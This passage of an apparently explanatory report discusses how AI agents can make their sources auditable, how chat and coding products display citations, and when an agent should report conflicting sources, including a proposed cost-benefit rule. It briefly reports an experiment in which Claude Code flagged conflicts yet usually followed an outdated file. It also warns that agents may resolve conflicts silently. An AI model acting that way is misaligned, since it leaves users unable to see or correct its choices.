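| Visible contradictions | Contradictions that the agent reports ÷ all contradictions between its sources | 1 of 4, or 0.25 |
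| Effort to audit | Minutes an expert spends checking a sample ÷ claims in the sample | 15 minutes for 5 claims, or 3 minutes each |

The researchers call an agent auditable if checking its work takes much less effort than producing it. This definition makes sense only if the comparison is with a person doing the research, because an agent can write a report in minutes. The number of steps and sources behind a claim can serve as an automatic estimate of the effort needed to check it.

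Nobody appears to have tested the complete proposal. The paper illustrates it with one question, four sources and three claims, and reports no trial with working agents or human auditors. It also explains the example's soundness score inconsistently, using valid citations in the figure's caption but claims with complete paths in the main text, which is the definition of coverage.

The graph can't directly record that one source contradicts another, because by definition no link can lead into a source. Yet the third measure counts contradictions between pairs of sources. That measure also requires someone to know about every contradiction, including those the agent missed, which is possible in a prepared test but rarely in ordinary use.

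Like citation recall and precision, the four measures don't show whether a source is outdated. Two manuals for different versions could also count as contradicting each other even though both are right. Labeling each source with its version, date and correction status would let a program separate these cases from real disagreements.

Other systems have some of the same parts. *AskChem* (2026) stores 2.4 million claims from chemistry papers, each with the paper's identifier and an exact quotation. It also stores 171,342 links, including "supports" and "contradicts" links. *AskChem* notes that this makes claims traceable, but not necessarily correct. *VeriGraph* (2026) connects the numbers in a data analysis to the calculations that produced them. Both show that agents can store this kind of record, but neither tests whether the four measures help a person find mistakes.

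### What products show

Chat products mostly show users which page goes with a statement. Ouyang and Narechania compared nine of them in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. All nine placed references within the answer, six also used a sidebar, and seven reacted when the user hovered over a reference. The researchers recorded whether a reference appeared as a number, address, icon or text, but they didn't look for version labels or correction notices. The products have changed since then.

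Developers who build their own agents can get more detail. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025, returns the exact passages that support an answer when the developer supplies the documents. Software copies the text from the document, so the model can't misquote it. In 2025, the documentation for OpenAI's web search tool described citations that give a page's title and address and show which part of the answer they cover, but don't quote the page.

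Version labels mostly reach the agent, not the user. Even when the agent uses Context7 or the manual inside the Next.js package, the user learns which version it read only if the agent mentions it in the answer.

Coding tools often show who wrote a change but not which references the author used. In 2025, for example, Claude Code by default added a line to each commit (a saved set of changes) naming Claude as a co-author. A reviewer who sees that line knows to expect AI-written code, but not which manual the agent read. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools show where a change came from, separate generated claims from evidence that a person has validated, and show unresolved doubts.

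| Place for the information | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | Connecting a statement to a page | Few people open it |
| Quoted passage | Checking the wording without a click | It may be outdated or leave out a condition |
| Version label | Spotting a page for the wrong release | The user also needs the installed version |
| Code comment | Explaining an unusual line to future readers | It can become stale |
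| Commit message or pull request | Recording what the agent read and tested for this change | Later readers may not look for it |

An agent should normally put the full record of its sources in the commit message or pull request, which describes the code at one moment and doesn't have to stay current. A code comment is better for a fact that explains why the code looks odd. For example, a comment beside an RP2350 pin setting could read "External resistor required: erratum E9, first revision sold". Including the revision lets a later reader see when the comment no longer applies. Copying every version number and access date into the code would create more text to maintain.

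### When to report a conflict

If an agent resolves a conflict silently, the user can't correct a bad choice or repair the outdated text. But a warning for every old web page would make the few that matter hard to notice. No study appears to have measured how many of these warnings people read before they start skipping them.

Warnings can make users trust an answer less. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with doubtful statements highlighted in orange and, in some of the answers, well-supported ones in green. On average, this group rated its trust 0.16 points lower than readers rated theirs for the same text without highlighting. Within the group, answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Participants also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, so the colours didn't lead them to read more carefully.

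People already adjust their checking to the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants described deciding whether to verify an answer based on the consequences of an error. An agent could use the same principle to decide what to report. The following rule is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. An agent should report a conflict if another source would change its answer or action, and:

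*chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong × chance that the note prevents the mistake > time to read the note*

Suppose the agent is 55% sure of a timeout, a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, and one user in ten would act on a note. The note would save an average of 81 seconds (0.45 × 30 minutes × 0.1). If it takes 15 seconds to read, it is worth including.

Suppose the agent has tested the value and has only a 1% chance of being wrong. The note would save less than two seconds, so the agent should put it in the record and not in the message. But if the same mistake could cause six hours of work, the note would save about 22 seconds, and the agent should report the conflict despite the successful test.

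These inputs are guesses, and an agent can't calculate them for every page it reads. A simpler version would work like this:

- *Keep the conflict in the record* if it wouldn't change the answer, or if a reliable test has settled it and a mistake would be cheap.
- *Add a line to the final message* if the conflict could change the answer and remains unsettled. The agent should also do this when the wrong text is in the user's own project, because the next session would otherwise start with the same error.
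- *Put the conflict at the top, before taking any action*, if a mistake could affect access, money, stored data or a live service.

The note should name both sources and say what the agent chose and why. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code pointed out nearly every conflict and still usually followed the outdated file, so a general warning that "sources disagree" isn't enough. For the pyflow project, a useful note would be "AGENTS.md gives an old path for the tests. I ran them from their current folder and left the file unchanged." For a live service, it could be "This procedure comes from a wiki page last edited in 2024, and I couldn't confirm it against the current settings."

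When several conflicts have the same cause, one note can cover them all. If a README written for an old release is wrong in six places, the user needs to know that it is out of date and that the agent followed the installed version. The six details can go in the record. Developers can log which notes lead users to change something and adjust the threshold accordingly.
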